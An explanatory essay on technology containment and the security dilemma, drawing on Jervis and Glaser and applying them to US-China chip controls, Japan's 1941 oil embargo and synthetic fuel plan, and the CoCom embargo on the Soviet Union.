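# Technology Containment and the Security Dilemma: When Export Controls Harden a Rival's Commitment

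## The security dilemma and how denying technology can set it off

Technology containment means denying a rival country technology to slow its military or economic rise. Governments do this mainly through export controls, which are rules that ban companies from selling certain goods, software or knowledge abroad, or require them to get a licence first. The United States and its allies used such rules against the Soviet Union during the Cold War. The US government now uses them against China, especially for advanced computer chips and the machines that make them.

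Supporters of containment expect it to leave the rival weaker than free trade would, while critics answer that it can also strengthen the rival's resolve. A government that loses access to a foreign technology may take the loss as proof of hostility and work on making the technology at home, with more money and for longer than if sales had continued. The critics' argument draws on an older idea in international relations, the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another state less safe, and both end up less secure.

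### How the dilemma works

Herz (1950) named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. He described groups that live side by side with no authority above them, so each must worry about being attacked or dominated by the others. Even if none of them wants conquest, each gathers power to escape the power of the others. Its neighbours then feel less safe and prepare for the worst. Because no group ever feels entirely safe, the competition has no natural end.

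Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, examined when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild, a question Herz had not explored far. Jervis observed that a person can put bars on the windows at home without alarming anyone except burglars, but states can rarely protect themselves without alarming others. Britain needed a navy large enough to protect its shipping, but a navy that size could also seize German trade and colonies. When Germany began to build a fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that Germany ran no comparable risk, since no naval victory would bring the British any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls the British position half correct, because the German fleet was an anti-British weapon but the British overlooked what their own fleet could do to Germany.

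The severity of the security dilemma depends largely on how badly a state would suffer if it trusted a rival and the rival took advantage. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, as an island, could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong powers on every side and would have been in grave danger by then, so it interfered early in its neighbours' affairs and alarmed them. A country that relies on a chokepoint, an input that few suppliers make and that it cannot quickly replace, is in something like Austria's position.

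Jervis then singled out two variables. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to protect one's own. A rough measure is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defence to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. If defence is cheaper, each reaction is smaller than the build-up that prompted it, and the arms race settles down. The second variable is whether states can tell offence from defence. A fort is clearly defensive because it cannot invade a neighbour, but most weapons are more ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles look purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Together, the two variables give four possible worlds.

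| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Arms races are likely and striking first is tempting. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists, but states' needs for security may be compatible. Most periods of history fit best here. |
| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. States get some warning of it. | Doubly stable. States can defend themselves without alarming others. |

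Mistaken beliefs about weapons can leave states less safe than they could be. European leaders in 1914 were convinced that attacking would win the war quickly, but trenches and machine guns favored defenders, and the loss of life was enormous. Jervis argues that if these leaders had understood the weapons they already had, they would have been in the safest of the four worlds.

Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, restated the theory and corrected a weakness in it. Glaser distinguishes states that expand only out of fear from "greedy" states, which have other reasons to expand and may also be afraid. Jervis had noted that states often cannot infer a rival's motives from its weapons and therefore assume the worst. Glaser objects that a state that has learned nothing new has no reason to change its opinion. Suspicion should grow only if the rival does something that a greedy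 state is more likely to do than one driven only by fear.

### Two models, two policies

Pressure can frighten a rival into competing harder, but it can also restrain a rival that would otherwise have gone further. Jervis contrasted these possibilities in a 1976 book, and MIT OpenCourseWare's handout *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* (2017) compares them.

In the spiral model, punishment leads to conflict. One state punishes another, believing this will make it behave better. The other, frightened or angry, widens its aims or becomes more willing to use force, and the first concludes that the punishment was too mild. In the deterrence model, concessions lead to conflict. One state gives way, hoping to satisfy the other, which decides that its threats have worked and makes new demands. When the first state finally stands firm, the other no longer believes its warnings and goes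 too far. The spiral model therefore implies a policy of conciliation, while the deterrence model implies firmness.

A country that imports most of its chips might double the subsidies to its own chipmakers a year after a rival restricts sales to it. An adviser to the restricting government who thinks in terms of spirals would see a frightened government protecting itself, and would propose loosening the restrictions or at least promising not to extend them. An adviser who thinks in terms of deterrence would see an ambition that predated the restrictions. That adviser would take the subsidies as proof that the restrictions were right and perhaps overdue, and would argue that loosening them would give the importing country the means to achieve its ambition. Both advisers would be looking at the same budget figures, and if the government tightened the restrictions and the subsidies rose again,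 each would feel confirmed.

Jervis gives an example of how officials can unknowingly rule out fear as a rival's motive. At the Senate hearings on the NATO treaty in 1949, Senator Tom Connally asked whether any nation that was not planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said no, and added a line from the Bible, "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." Someone who is sure that his good intentions are obvious has to treat every objection as an admission of aggressive intent. Glaser, drawing on work by Andrew Kydd, notes that a spiral can start even without Acheson's certainty, once one side thinks the other might feel safe, because a state that feels safe has little innocent reason to arm.

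The opposite mistake does at least as much harm. British leaders in the 1930s thought the First World War had been an avoidable accident, and they treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances. Their policy would have suited a Germany content with its place in Europe, but Jervis writes that it "helped destroy Europe" when applied to Hitler's Germany.

MIT OpenCourseWare lists conditions for choosing between threats and concessions. Threats are safest against an aggressor that knows itself to be one, because it is only probing to see whether others have found it out. They are riskier against a state that believes its claims are legitimate, even if it is wrong. Concessions are more dangerous when the thing conceded is cumulative and adds to what the other side can take next. For technology, these conditions conflict. Chipmaking machines are about as cumulative as any good, which is a strong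 argument for withholding them, but a government that regards economic development as its right will feel the refusal as an injury. The choice is hard even in hindsight. In *Psychology and Security*, Jervis admits that he has given different answers over the years to whether each side's search for security drove the Cold War.

### From arms to technology

Lim and Ferguson, in *Conscious Decoupling*, a chapter on the 2019 disputes between the United States and China, extend the theory from weapons to trade. They describe a "technology security dilemma" in which each government takes measures it considers legitimate protection but the other sees as a threat. Their main example is semiconductors. China imported roughly 90% of its chips, and its government tried to end that dependence with multibillion-dollar investment funds, purchases of foreign companies and, allegedly, industrial espionage.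 American officials saw these efforts as a danger to national security, so they blocked acquisitions, brought indictments and barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecommunications firms ZTE (for three months in 2018) and Huawei. Lim and Ferguson write that the Chinese government then "doubled down" on self-sufficiency, which renewed American concerns.

They find the same cycle in China's support for "national champions", the large firms it helps compete abroad. State support makes foreign governments suspect that the firms will do the state's bidding. These governments then shut the firms out, and China responds with more support.

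Lim and Ferguson's account is persuasive about the sequence of events but weaker on cause. Xi Jinping had already called foreign control of core technology China's greatest hidden danger in 2016, before the measures against ZTE and Huawei, and the American complaints of 2018 and 2019 were partly about Chinese industrial policies that already existed. China's drive for self-sufficiency was already under way and then grew stronger, but Lim and Ferguson do not estimate how strong it would have become without the American measures.

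Part of the trouble is that chips, software and many other goods are dual-use, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. For a long time, American policy towards China relied on telling civilian buyers from military ones. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) traces how this worked. Under a 1996 rule, American firms could sell Chinese civilian buyers computers of up to 7,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence, while the limit for military buyers was 2,000 million. In 2020, the United States exported $22.6 billion of controlled dual-use technology to China, 97.9% of it without a licence.

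The best-known instrument of this policy is the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that may receive controlled American goods only under licence. The department started it in 1997 to flag buyers who might divert goods to programmes for weapons of mass destruction. In 2007 it widened the grounds to any activity against American national security or foreign policy interests. By April 2025, on Kot's count, the list held 1,083 Russian and 1,065 Chinese entries, with the United Arab Emirates a distant third at 185. The number of Chinese entries that the department had justified by military use in China rose from 132 in May 2019 to 712 in March 2025. (Kot sorted the justifications with a language model and checked the doubtful ones by hand, so the split between reasons is approximate.)

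Kot's explanation for the growth extends Jervis's second variable. Earlier writers asked how easily an observer can tell a technology's civilian use from its military use. Kot argues that the answer also depends on which country owns the technology. The US government worries far less about Taiwan's dominance in advanced chips than about China's progress in them, although the technology is much the same. Kot points to two features of a country, which are how far private firms must serve the state and how closely the civilian and military industries work together. The first shows in firms' ownership, in party organisations inside them and in their reliance on cheap state credit. Where both ties are close, a foreign government cannot be confident that a chip sold to a civilian firm will stay with that firm.

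The history fits this reasonably well. Under Mao, when the state owned nearly all of China's economy, the United States embargoed nearly all trade with the country. It loosened controls as private business grew from the 1980s. Under Xi, the party has tightened its hold on companies and promoted "military-civil fusion", a strategy for bringing civilian technology into the armed forces. The US government added more and more firms to its trade restriction lists, then restricted the whole country with the chip rules of October 2022.

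There are reasons for caution, and Kot gives several of them. This is one case, told largely from the American side. Hostility may be the cause of both the controls and the belief that Chinese firms are arms of the state. In the 1980s, the US government sold China torpedoes and artillery-locating radar because it wanted a stronger counterweight to the Soviet Union, so it had no need to ask whether a buyer was civilian. The American defence industry is also closely tied to civilian firms, by some scholarly accounts more closely than China's. Such ties seem to cause alarm only when there is already some other reason for suspicion.

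The target, in turn, has to judge whether an export control is defensive or offensive. The same rule can keep a state's technology from leaking to a foreign army and can hold back a competitor's whole economy by withholding inputs it needs. Kot compares this ambiguity to the old difficulty of telling offensive weapons from defensive ones. Even if a government is sincere when it announces a narrow military purpose, the target has no way to verify that purpose.

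Lim and Ferguson propose ways for the United States and China to reassure each other by making their intentions easier to read. The United States could bind itself not to interfere with the markets that supply Chinese firms, with an enforcement mechanism like the World Trade Organization's and the European Union and Japan as monitors. Failing that, Congress could define by law when the government may intervene. China could limit the state's influence over its technology companies. Huawei might appoint independent directors, license its 5G technology to foreign firms, or list its shares on an American exchange, which would subject it to strict reporting rules. The two governments might also negotiate a treaty, modeled on the arms limitation treaties of the 1970s, that separates their most sensitive industries and leaves other trade alone.

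The authors doubt that these ideas are realistic in the present state of relations, and they see no easy way to agree on rules or enforce them. They also suggest that separation may ease the dilemma by itself, since a country with its own supply chain has less to fear from a cut-off. Jervis describes a similar trade-off from the nuclear age. Some American analysts around 1960 thought that both sides would be safer if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, even though the United States would lose some power to coerce it. That loss is too great for anyone whose aim is containment, because the controls are meant to preserve the power to coerce. Kot also expects rivals who no longer depend on each other to keep competing through domestic subsidies.

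### From denial to entrenchment

A burst of spending after a restriction may fade when relations improve. The critics' stronger claim is that denial leads to entrenchment, a commitment that outlasts the pressure that prompted it. Several steps separate denial from entrenchment, and each could fail.

The security dilemma begins with the target's opinion of its rival, which export controls can change. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the target sees a 50% chance that the rival seeks containment and a 50% chance that it seeks only its own security. The target would expect export controls with a probability of 80% from a rival seeking containment and 40% from one seeking only security. The probability of containment together with controls is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, and the probability of security-seeking together with controls is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If the rival imposes controls, the target's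 estimate that it faces containment rises from 50% to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.20), or about 67%.

The estimate rises because a rival bent on containment is twice as likely as a cautious one to impose controls (80% against 40%). If both were equally likely to impose them, the estimate would stay at 50% because, as Glaser points out, the target would learn nothing new. A rule so narrow that a cautious state would very probably have adopted it too therefore does little harm to trust. Had the rival imposed no controls, the estimate would have fallen to 25%. The change also depends on the starting estimate, so a target already 95% sure of containment moves only to about 97%. Kot thinks that Chinese suspicion of the United States has been fairly constant. If that is right, American controls had little room to raise it, and any growth in China's commitment would have to come from the later steps.

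Denying technology also changes how companies choose suppliers. A manufacturer with no view of the rival's intentions may still notice that a government can cut off a foreign supplier by decree. It starts to give some orders to a domestic supplier that it had passed over as more expensive or worse. The domestic supplier gains revenue and, perhaps more valuable, a demanding customer that reports the product's faults. Lim and Ferguson mention reports of Chinese consumers giving up iPhones for Huawei phones out of patriotism, but a firm can have reason to switch out of prudence alone.

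A restriction also changes politics in the rival country. Before it, officials who favour imports can say that foreign goods are cheaper and better and that the supply is safe. Afterwards they can no longer say the supply is safe, and opponents who had warned of dependence for years look far-sighted. New factories then create owners, workers and local governments with a stake in protection. Jervis noted similarly that even peaceful states find it hard to cooperate when a military-industrial complex values arms for its own reasons. By contrast, trade can create a constituency for more trade. Kot, following the historian of export controls Hugo Meijer, describes how American sales to China in the 1980s began as strategy against the Soviet Union and ended by creating an industry lobby for more sales.

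Finally, money already spent changes which choice is sensible. In a second illustration, again with invented numbers, a cut-off would cost the target 100 if it had no domestic substitute. Building a substitute costs 30, and running it costs 5 more than importing. A country without a substitute compares 35 with the expected loss from a cut-off, so building is worthwhile if the chance of a cut-off exceeds 35%. A country that has already built one cannot recover the 30. It compares only the extra 5 with the expected loss, so abandoning the substitute makes sense only if the chance of a cut-off is below 5%. Between 5% and 35%, two governments that see the same risk will rationally choose differently if only one has already built the substitute. The calculation depends on the expected future of the trade rather than its present volume, an idea that trade-expectations theory applies to decisions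 to go to war.

This example combines the two illustrations. Suppose a rival bent on containment would cut off supplies with a probability of 50%, and a cautious one with a probability of 10%. At the target's original estimate of the rival's intentions, the chance of a cut-off is 30%, and the target goes on importing. After the controls, the target thinks there is a 67% chance that the rival is bent on containment. The chance of a cut-off rises to about 37%, and the target builds a factory. If the rival later lifts the controls and the target becomes certain that it is cautious, the chance of a cut-off falls to 10%, which is still twice the level at which closing the factory would make sense.

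The same arithmetic shows how containment can work. If the substitute cost 120 to build instead of 30, the target would not build it even if a cut-off were certain. It would remain dependent and resentful. In a related argument, Jervis holds that coercion can succeed only if a state can make deadlock the worst outcome for the other side. Otherwise the other side can refuse to cooperate, and is likely to conclude that it faces an aggressor. The success of containment therefore depends a good deal on the cost of replacing the particular thing withheld, which the theory leaves open. Governments often misjudge that cost, and it can fall as domestic firms gain experience.

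### Three tests, and two things to measure

Spending on self-reliance that follows a restriction is weak evidence that the restriction caused it. Three tests help to sort the cases.

The timing test is whether the rival's commitment grew after the restriction or was already under way. A plan dated and budgeted before the restriction is evidence against the claim that the restriction hardened the commitment. It isn't decisive, because a government may act early when it expects a restriction.

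The counterfactual test is whether the commitment would have grown as much without the restriction. This test is the hardest to apply because nobody can observe what would have happened if sales had continued. The best substitutes are comparisons, for instance with an industry in the same country that kept its foreign suppliers, or with the targets the government had set before the restriction.

The persistence test is whether the commitment survived when the restriction was loosened. A programme that shrinks once imports resume was a stopgap, while one that survives is entrenched. It may survive because the government still believes its rival is hostile, or because the government trusts the rival well enough but keeps a factory it has already paid for, and the test cannot distinguish between these reasons. A partial or revocable loosening is a poor test because it may barely change the expected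 chance of a cut-off.

All three tests concern commitment rather than capability. Commitment is the money, laws, purchasing rules and years of promised support that a government and its firms put in. Capability is what they can make, how well and in what quantity. Localization, the replacement of foreign suppliers by domestic ones, is easy to mistake for capability because it is expressed as a percentage, the domestic share of purchases. That share can rise just because buyers have accepted worse products. A restriction may raise a rival's commitment at once and hold down its capability for a decade. Critics who cite the rival's budgets and supporters who cite its inferior chips would then both be right. The extra effort may later close the gap, or it may fail and leave the rival more determined but no more capable than before.

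## Japan, 1937 to 1941: the fuel embargo and the decision for war

When the United States stopped selling oil to Japan in the summer of 1941, Japan had been at war in China for four years, and it had begun trying to free itself from foreign oil before any American restriction. Japan attacked the United States that December. The sequence looks like the spiral model, in which pressure frightens a rival into fighting, but the embargo came too late to explain the war in China or the start of Japan's effort to end its dependence on foreign oil.

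### A fuel plan older than the embargoes

Japan produced little of the oil it used. *Synthetic Fuel Production in Prewar and World War II Japan* (Stranges, 2003) reports that in 1936 the empire produced about half a million tons of crude and imported 2.14 million tons of crude and 2.5 million tons of petroleum products. *Japan Protests U.S. Embargo*, a popular history page from WW2 Days, puts the American share of Japan's oil at roughly 80%. This dependence was most dangerous for the navy because it had been moving its ships from coal to oil since 1909.

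Coal was more plentiful, and chemists knew three ways of getting liquid fuel from it. Low-temperature carbonization heats coal without air and distils the resulting tar. Hydrogenation combines coal with hydrogen under high pressure. Fischer-Tropsch synthesis turns coal into gas and then, over a catalyst, into liquid. Japanese laboratories were working on all three by 1927. The government began a subsidy programme in July 1936. In August 1937, a month after full-scale war with China broke out, it drafted a Seven Year Plan for 87 plants at a cost of ¥750 million. The plants were to make two million kilolitres of gasoline and fuel oil a year, which the government expected to meet half of civilian demand.

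Output peaked in 1944 at less than 6% of that. The table compares the plan, as Stranges describes it, with the 1944 figures in *Japanese Research on Fuels* (Thornton, 1947), which come from American naval investigators.

| Process | Planned output per year (kilolitres) | Output in 1944 (kilolitres) | Share of plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogenation | 1,000,000 | 700 | under 0.1% |
| Fischer-Tropsch | 500,000 | 17,800 | 3.6% |
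| Low-temperature carbonization | 500,000 | 95,400 | 19% |
| **Total** | **2,000,000** | **113,900** | **5.7%** |

Japan was committed to making synthetic fuel, but its capability barely grew. The simplest process did best, and the one that Japanese engineers considered most promising produced almost nothing. Stranges mainly blames haste. The laboratory research was first-rate, but the engineers built full-size plants with too little experience of pilot plants, where they would have found the faults cheaply. The Fischer-Tropsch plant at Amagasaki could in theory make 30,000 tons a year, but it made 200 kilolitres in 1943 and 130 in 1944. Nickel, iron and plant equipment were also short, and the navy's secrecy caused conflict between its researchers and civilian scientists.

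### From a moral embargo to an oil cut-off

The first American restriction had no legal force. On 1 July 1938 the State Department told aircraft makers that it strongly opposed sales to countries whose air forces attacked civilians, and exports of aircraft to Japan stopped. On 20 December 1939, according to the Gisborne Herald's *U.S. Moral Embargo* (1939), the department extended this "moral embargo" to plans, plants, manufacturing rights and technical information for making aviation gasoline. It had not objected earlier when the American company Universal Oil Products negotiated to install such processes abroad. In a letter, the department gave the continued bombing of civilians as the reason for the change.

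Compulsory controls followed in 1940. The State Department's history, *Relations With Japan 1938-1940*, explains that the United States gave six months' notice in July 1939 that it would end its commercial treaty with Japan, which removed the legal obstacle to an embargo. The Export Control Act of 2 July 1940 allowed the president to restrict exports of war materials. From August officials refused licences to ship aviation gasoline and most machine tools to Japan, and in September the government announced a ban on exporting iron and steel scrap.

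Japan could still buy ordinary crude oil from the United States. A State Department memorandum from the spring of 1941 warned that Japan had arranged to obtain more American oil than it had received in any year of the war in China, although about three-quarters had yet to ship. Japanese buyers were also getting around the ban on aviation gasoline by choosing high-grade crudes that could easily be refined into it.

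Japan negotiated for more oil from the Dutch East Indies, but the talks broke down in June. On 2 July Japan's leaders held an imperial conference, a meeting in the emperor's presence to formally approve major decisions, and resolved to advance into the south of French Indochina even at the risk of war with Britain and the United States. Japanese forces began moving in during the last week of July. Morton records in *Japan's Decision for War*, a US Army history, that President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States on 26 July, against the advice of his chief of naval operations, Admiral Stark. Britain and the Dutch supported the measure, so Japan had no other large supplier to turn to.

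The freeze became an oil embargo because Japan now needed licences to pay in dollars, and Dean Acheson, the future secretary of state, refused to grant them. The Globalist's *The Day That Lives in Infamy* presents Acheson as confident that "no rational Japanese" could expect an attack on the United States to end in anything but disaster. Roosevelt left the refusals in place, apparently because he feared looking like an appeaser. Lehmann (2009) instead concludes that the embargo was purposeful and grew out of a policy dating from just after the First World War. The embargo surprised the Japanese government. *Period of Tension Prior to the Pacific War*, a history written from the Japanese navy's standpoint, reports that leaders in Tokyo had put the chance of an economic rupture at 50 percent or less.

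### The shrinking reserve

Japan had built up a large fuel stockpile, which Stranges puts at 60 million barrels at the time of Pearl Harbor. With wartime needs of 30 million barrels a year and domestic production of 2.5 million, that would last about 26 months. Japan's leaders were more pessimistic. Admiral Osami Nagano, the chief of the naval general staff, told the emperor that the fleet could fight for a year and a half. Teiichi Suzuki, president of the Planning Board, which coordinated the war economy, told the imperial conference of 6 September that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July (*Explanation by President of the Planning Board Suzuki at the Imperial Conference*). The estimates presumably rest on different assumptions about fighting and civilian use, but they all implied that Japan's position would weaken the longer it waited.

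Nagano gave a second reason for haste in *Explanation by Chief of Naval General Staff Nagano at the Imperial Conference*. He said American forces in the Far East were growing so fast that Japan would find them difficult to oppose by the second half of 1942. He expected a long war, did not promise victory, and said Japan had no means of breaking the enemy's will. But he argued that if war had to come, Japan should not be forced into it later on much worse terms. The conference agreed to keep negotiating, but to decide on war if there was little prospect of success by early October.

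A government in this position has to choose between going to war now and waiting for a possible settlement while war gets harder to fight. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it values a settlement at 100, a war now at 40 and a war in a year's time at 10. If the chance of a settlement within the year is *p*, waiting is worth 100*p* + 10(1 − *p*), which is more than 40 only if *p* is greater than one-third. If a war in a year's time were still worth 40, any chance of a settlement would justify waiting. An oil embargo lowers the value of a later war, so the government needs a better chance of a settlement to justify giving diplomats more time.

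Officials made a similar comparison in late October, when they studied the effect of putting off war until March 1942. *Conclusions Reached After Study of "The Outline for the Execution"* judged March better than December for foreign relations, because the Soviet Union and Britain would be weaker by then, but hopeless militarily. Allied air strength in the region had grown by a little over 10% in two months, about 4,000 soldiers a month were arriving in the Philippines and Malaya, and eleven new air bases there would be ready early in 1942. The officials also saw no hope that the United States would soon accept Japan's terms. They recommended starting the war in early December at the latest.

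The alternative to war was to wait and make oil from coal. Ministers and military commanders debated this on 1 and 2 November at a liaison conference, where they set policy together. General Hideki Tojo later described the exchange to the war crimes tribunal in Tokyo in *Outline of Debates on Policy Governing Negotiations with United States*. Those who wanted to avoid war said that Japan could get along somehow if it solved its liquid fuel problem, and they proposed expanding synthetic production. Their opponents replied that reaching the minimum of four million tons a year would take four to seven years, while the navy and the air force would have to stop operating within two years. The conference chose to negotiate and prepare for war at the same time.

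Fumimaro Konoye, whom Tojo had replaced as prime minister in October, remembered a much more hopeful estimate. Konoye (1946), in *Memoirs of Prince Konoye*, says the Planning Board reported that two billion yen would raise synthetic oil output to four million tons by the end of 1944. Seizing the Indies would yield no more than 300,000 tons in the first year and 1.5 million in the second, since the defenders would wreck the wells. On these figures, building synthetic oil plants was a better way to get oil than going to war.

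Both witnesses had a stake in their accounts, since Konoye was explaining a failed premiership and Tojo was defending himself before a court. But the pessimists were right about synthetic fuel. Output in 1944 was less than a thirtieth of what Konoye said the board had promised, even if wartime shortages account for some of the gap. The failure of the 1937 plan mattered to the decision for war because a working fuel industry would have strengthened the case for waiting.

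### The trade a state expects

*Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), by Dale Copeland, builds a general theory around calculations like these. Liberal scholars generally expect trade to prevent war because fighting would destroy it, while realists expect dependence to cause war because it leaves a state vulnerable. Copeland thinks either can happen, depending on the trade a state expects in future. A state that expects good trade has a reason to stay at peace even if it trades little now, but one that expects to lose a vital supply may fight while it still has the means. Japan in 1941 illustrates the difference between current and expected trade. That spring, its orders for American oil were at their highest since the war in China began, so a forecast based on current trade would have pointed towards peace. Four months later, Japan expected to get almost no American oil.

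McAllister, Fordham and colleagues (2016), in *Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11*, debate the book with its author. Copeland finds support for the theory in 86.7% of the cases he counts. Benjamin Fordham, his harshest reviewer, objects that every case is a crisis, a war or the period leading up to one, which leaves out rivals whose trade kept them at peace. Fordham also rejects Copeland's view that domestic politics hardly ever matters in decisions for war. He argues that Japanese leaders may not have discussed domestic pressure in 1941, but assassinations and other forms of selection had already helped determine who led the country. Different leaders might have accepted a lesser place in the world for Japan rather than start a war that many of the actual leaders expected to lose. Konoye's memoirs give Fordham some support. When Konoye called it foolish to fight over goods that Japan could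 make at home, Suzuki agreed, but added that opening hostilities was a matter of domestic politics.

*An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) raises a different objection, that studies of this kind do not trace expectations back to objective features of the international system. The gap is serious in Japan's case because its leaders expected to lose American trade partly as a result of their own armies' actions.

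### Japan's advances came first

The opposing reading starts with Japan's military expansion, which no American embargo prompted. Morton dates the programme of expansion to 1936, when the army's aims became government policy. They included a "firm position" on the Asian mainland and a move into southeast Asia for raw materials. The army grew from 20 divisions to 50 between 1936 and 1941.

The restrictions followed Japanese advances fairly closely. Washington introduced the moral embargo in response to the bombing of Chinese cities, and gave notice that it would end the commercial treaty after repeated harm to American lives and property in China. It announced the scrap ban in September 1940, the same month that Japanese troops entered northern Indochina and Japan signed its alliance with Germany and Italy. It froze Japanese assets in response to Japan's move into southern Indochina. Japanese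 advances do not fully explain the restrictions, since the United States was also rearming in 1940 and wanted strategic materials for itself. The State Department's history is a government's account of its own conduct, but the order of events is not in doubt.

On this view the United States was too slow to be firm. Joseph Grew, its ambassador in Tokyo, cabled in September 1940 that Japan had trampled on American rights "in exact ratio" to its belief that Americans would not use their power. He warned in the same cable that an oil embargo would probably bring retaliation, perhaps a sudden strike by the Japanese army or navy, but he thought only a show of force, with the will to use it, could hold Japan back. Tojo reasoned similarly about the Americans. On 14 October 1941 he refused Konoye's plea to agree to withdraw troops from China, arguing that if Japan yielded, the United States would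 become more and more high-handed.

Japan could also have tried to regain its oil supply by withdrawing from China, but it chose not to. Its minimum demands of 6 September required the United States and Britain to resume trade, end their aid to the Chinese government and stop strengthening their bases in the Far East. In a monograph on the decision for war, Jeffrey Record calls Japanese aggression the root cause but also faults both sides for miscalculating, which seems about right. Japan was a "greedy" state in Glaser's sense, meaning that it had reasons to expand besides fear, though by the autumn of 1941 it was also afraid.

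### Timing, counterfactual and persistence

Japan's drive for synthetic fuel began too early to show that embargoes harden commitment. Its plan and budget came more than two years before Washington withheld aviation-gasoline technology. In 1940, shortly after that refusal, the Japanese government narrowed its support to plants already built or scheduled because it was struggling to pay for the plan. It widened the support again in 1941. Stranges concludes that the embargoes added to the urgency but did not create it. Stockpiling is better evidence for the critics of containment. Suzuki told the September conference that Japan had bought ¥660 million of critical materials since late 1940, as relations with the United States worsened.

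The evidence that the embargo led to the decision for war is mixed. Japan began preparing for operations in southeast Asia in late 1940, and Admiral Yamamoto had thought of attacking Pearl Harbor by about January 1941. But the army and navy did not agree on an offensive strategy against the Western powers until mid-August, about three weeks after the asset freeze, and every deadline for war came after that.

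It is harder to judge what Japan would have done if American oil had kept arriving. It would almost certainly have stayed in China, and Nagano would still have worried about American rearmament. The case against delay in the October studies rested mainly on Allied reinforcements, which continued oil shipments would not have stopped. But Konoye's side could have argued that waiting would do Japan little harm, and the navy, which had wanted an agreement, would have had less reason to hurry. Japan already had the ambition to control its neighbours before the embargo, but the embargo probably brought the war forward and may have turned a possible war into a certain one.

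The persistence test never took place, because the United States did not loosen the embargo before the attack. Japan came closest to proposing one on 20 November, when it offered to withdraw from southern Indochina at once if the United States would supply oil and stop obstructing its settlement with China. The offer suggests that the embargo had some power to restrain Japan. Secretary of State Cordell Hull thought that accepting the terms would be "virtually a surrender" by the United States. On 1 December, an imperial conference decided on war.

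Japanese industry later gave up coal when petroleum was available. Nagai (2025), in *From Coal to Petroleum*, describes how makers of acetaldehyde, an industrial chemical, switched quickly to petroleum-based methods between 1960 and 1964. This suggests that the attachment to coal was not permanent, but defeat and a new political order had changed so much by then that the switch is weak evidence about the wartime programme.

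### Fuel and know-how

A country that loses its fuel supply can estimate how many months remain before its ships stop. If a rival instead refuses to sell it better machines, it falls behind, but its existing machines keep running, at least while spare parts last, so it faces no similar deadline for deciding on war. An army can also seize oil fields much more easily than it can capture the skill to design a refinery.

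The United States denied Japan both the technology for making aviation gasoline and the oil itself, which allows a rough comparison. Washington withheld the technology for a year and a half before it cut off the oil, and Japan responded with protests and purchases of better crude. Only the oil cut-off led Japan to set a timetable for war. Conquest was also a poor way to make up for the missing technology. Suzuki warned in September 1941 that high-octane gasoline might stay difficult to obtain even if Japan took the southern territories, though he trusted that research on substitutes would help. Stranges writes that by the last months of the war Japan had 100-octane gasoline only in laboratory quantities. Bombing and the submarine blockade explain much of that shortage, so the 1939 refusal to share the technology cannot account for all of it.

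## The Western embargo on the Soviet Union, 1949 to 1994

The United States and its allies withheld advanced technology from the Soviet Union for more than four decades. They coordinated the embargo through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which operated from January 1950 to 1994. The United States had withheld refining technology from Japan for barely two years before the two countries went to war, but the Soviet embargo lasted long enough to see what a determined government could do without the technology it was denied. Computing is a good industry for studying the effects because Soviet engineers started at almost the same time as Western ones, fell behind, and ended up copying an American design.

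### How CoCom worked

The American controls came first, with the Export Control Act of 1949, which gave the Commerce Department peacetime authority over exports of critical goods and technical knowledge. In a 2022 history of American controls, Mario Daniels and John Krige treat the act as the start of a "national security" regime meant to preserve the country's lead over the Soviet Union. According to a review of the book in Phenomenal World, however, Congress also wanted to hold down prices at home, and the dispute that nearly killed the bill was over edible fats and oils. By 1951, after the first Soviet atomic test and the outbreak of the Korean War, the controls had plainly become an economic weapon.

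American export controls would have achieved little without Western Europe, which traded far more with the East. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (US Office of Technology Assessment, 1979) explains that Washington got its allies to join through aid. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was only about $1.8 billion. Even so, several governments had doubts, and CoCom remained a gentlemen's agreement without a treaty.

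CoCom kept separate lists for weapons, nuclear materials and dual-use industrial goods such as computers and jet engines. Members argued mostly about the industrial list, which had three grades. They agreed not to sell the most sensitive items without the committee's permission. They could sell items in the second grade up to a fixed quantity, and those in the third in any quantity as long as they monitored how the buyer used the goods and reported the sale. Members reviewed the lists every few years, and any change needed unanimous consent.

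A firm that wanted to sell an embargoed item could ask for a one-time exception. National representatives met in Paris every week to consider these requests, and a single objection was enough to block one. They seldom objected, and in 1977 the committee rejected 31 of 1,087 requests. The United States opposed 30 of those 31. Yet American firms made nearly half of the requests, largely because they led the world in computers, which accounted for 63% of the value of approved exceptions that year.

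CoCom could not punish anyone. Governments prosecuted their own firms under their own laws, some more willingly than others. A government could also override the committee's refusal by citing its national interest, but this happened only about a dozen times in thirty years. Governments much more often kept awkward cases away from the committee. The United States also claimed authority over American goods after they had left the country, so a French firm needed an American licence to resell them to Moscow.

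### Soviet computing before and during the embargo

Soviet engineers began building their first electronic computer, the MESM, in 1948, before CoCom existed. It ran in 1951, two years after the first British machine of its type, when no other country in continental Europe had one. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, attributes the later isolation of Soviet computing largely to Soviet choices. Other industrial countries responded to America's growing dominance by letting American companies in and learning from them. The Soviet government kept its distance because it wanted an independent capability in a strategic technology.

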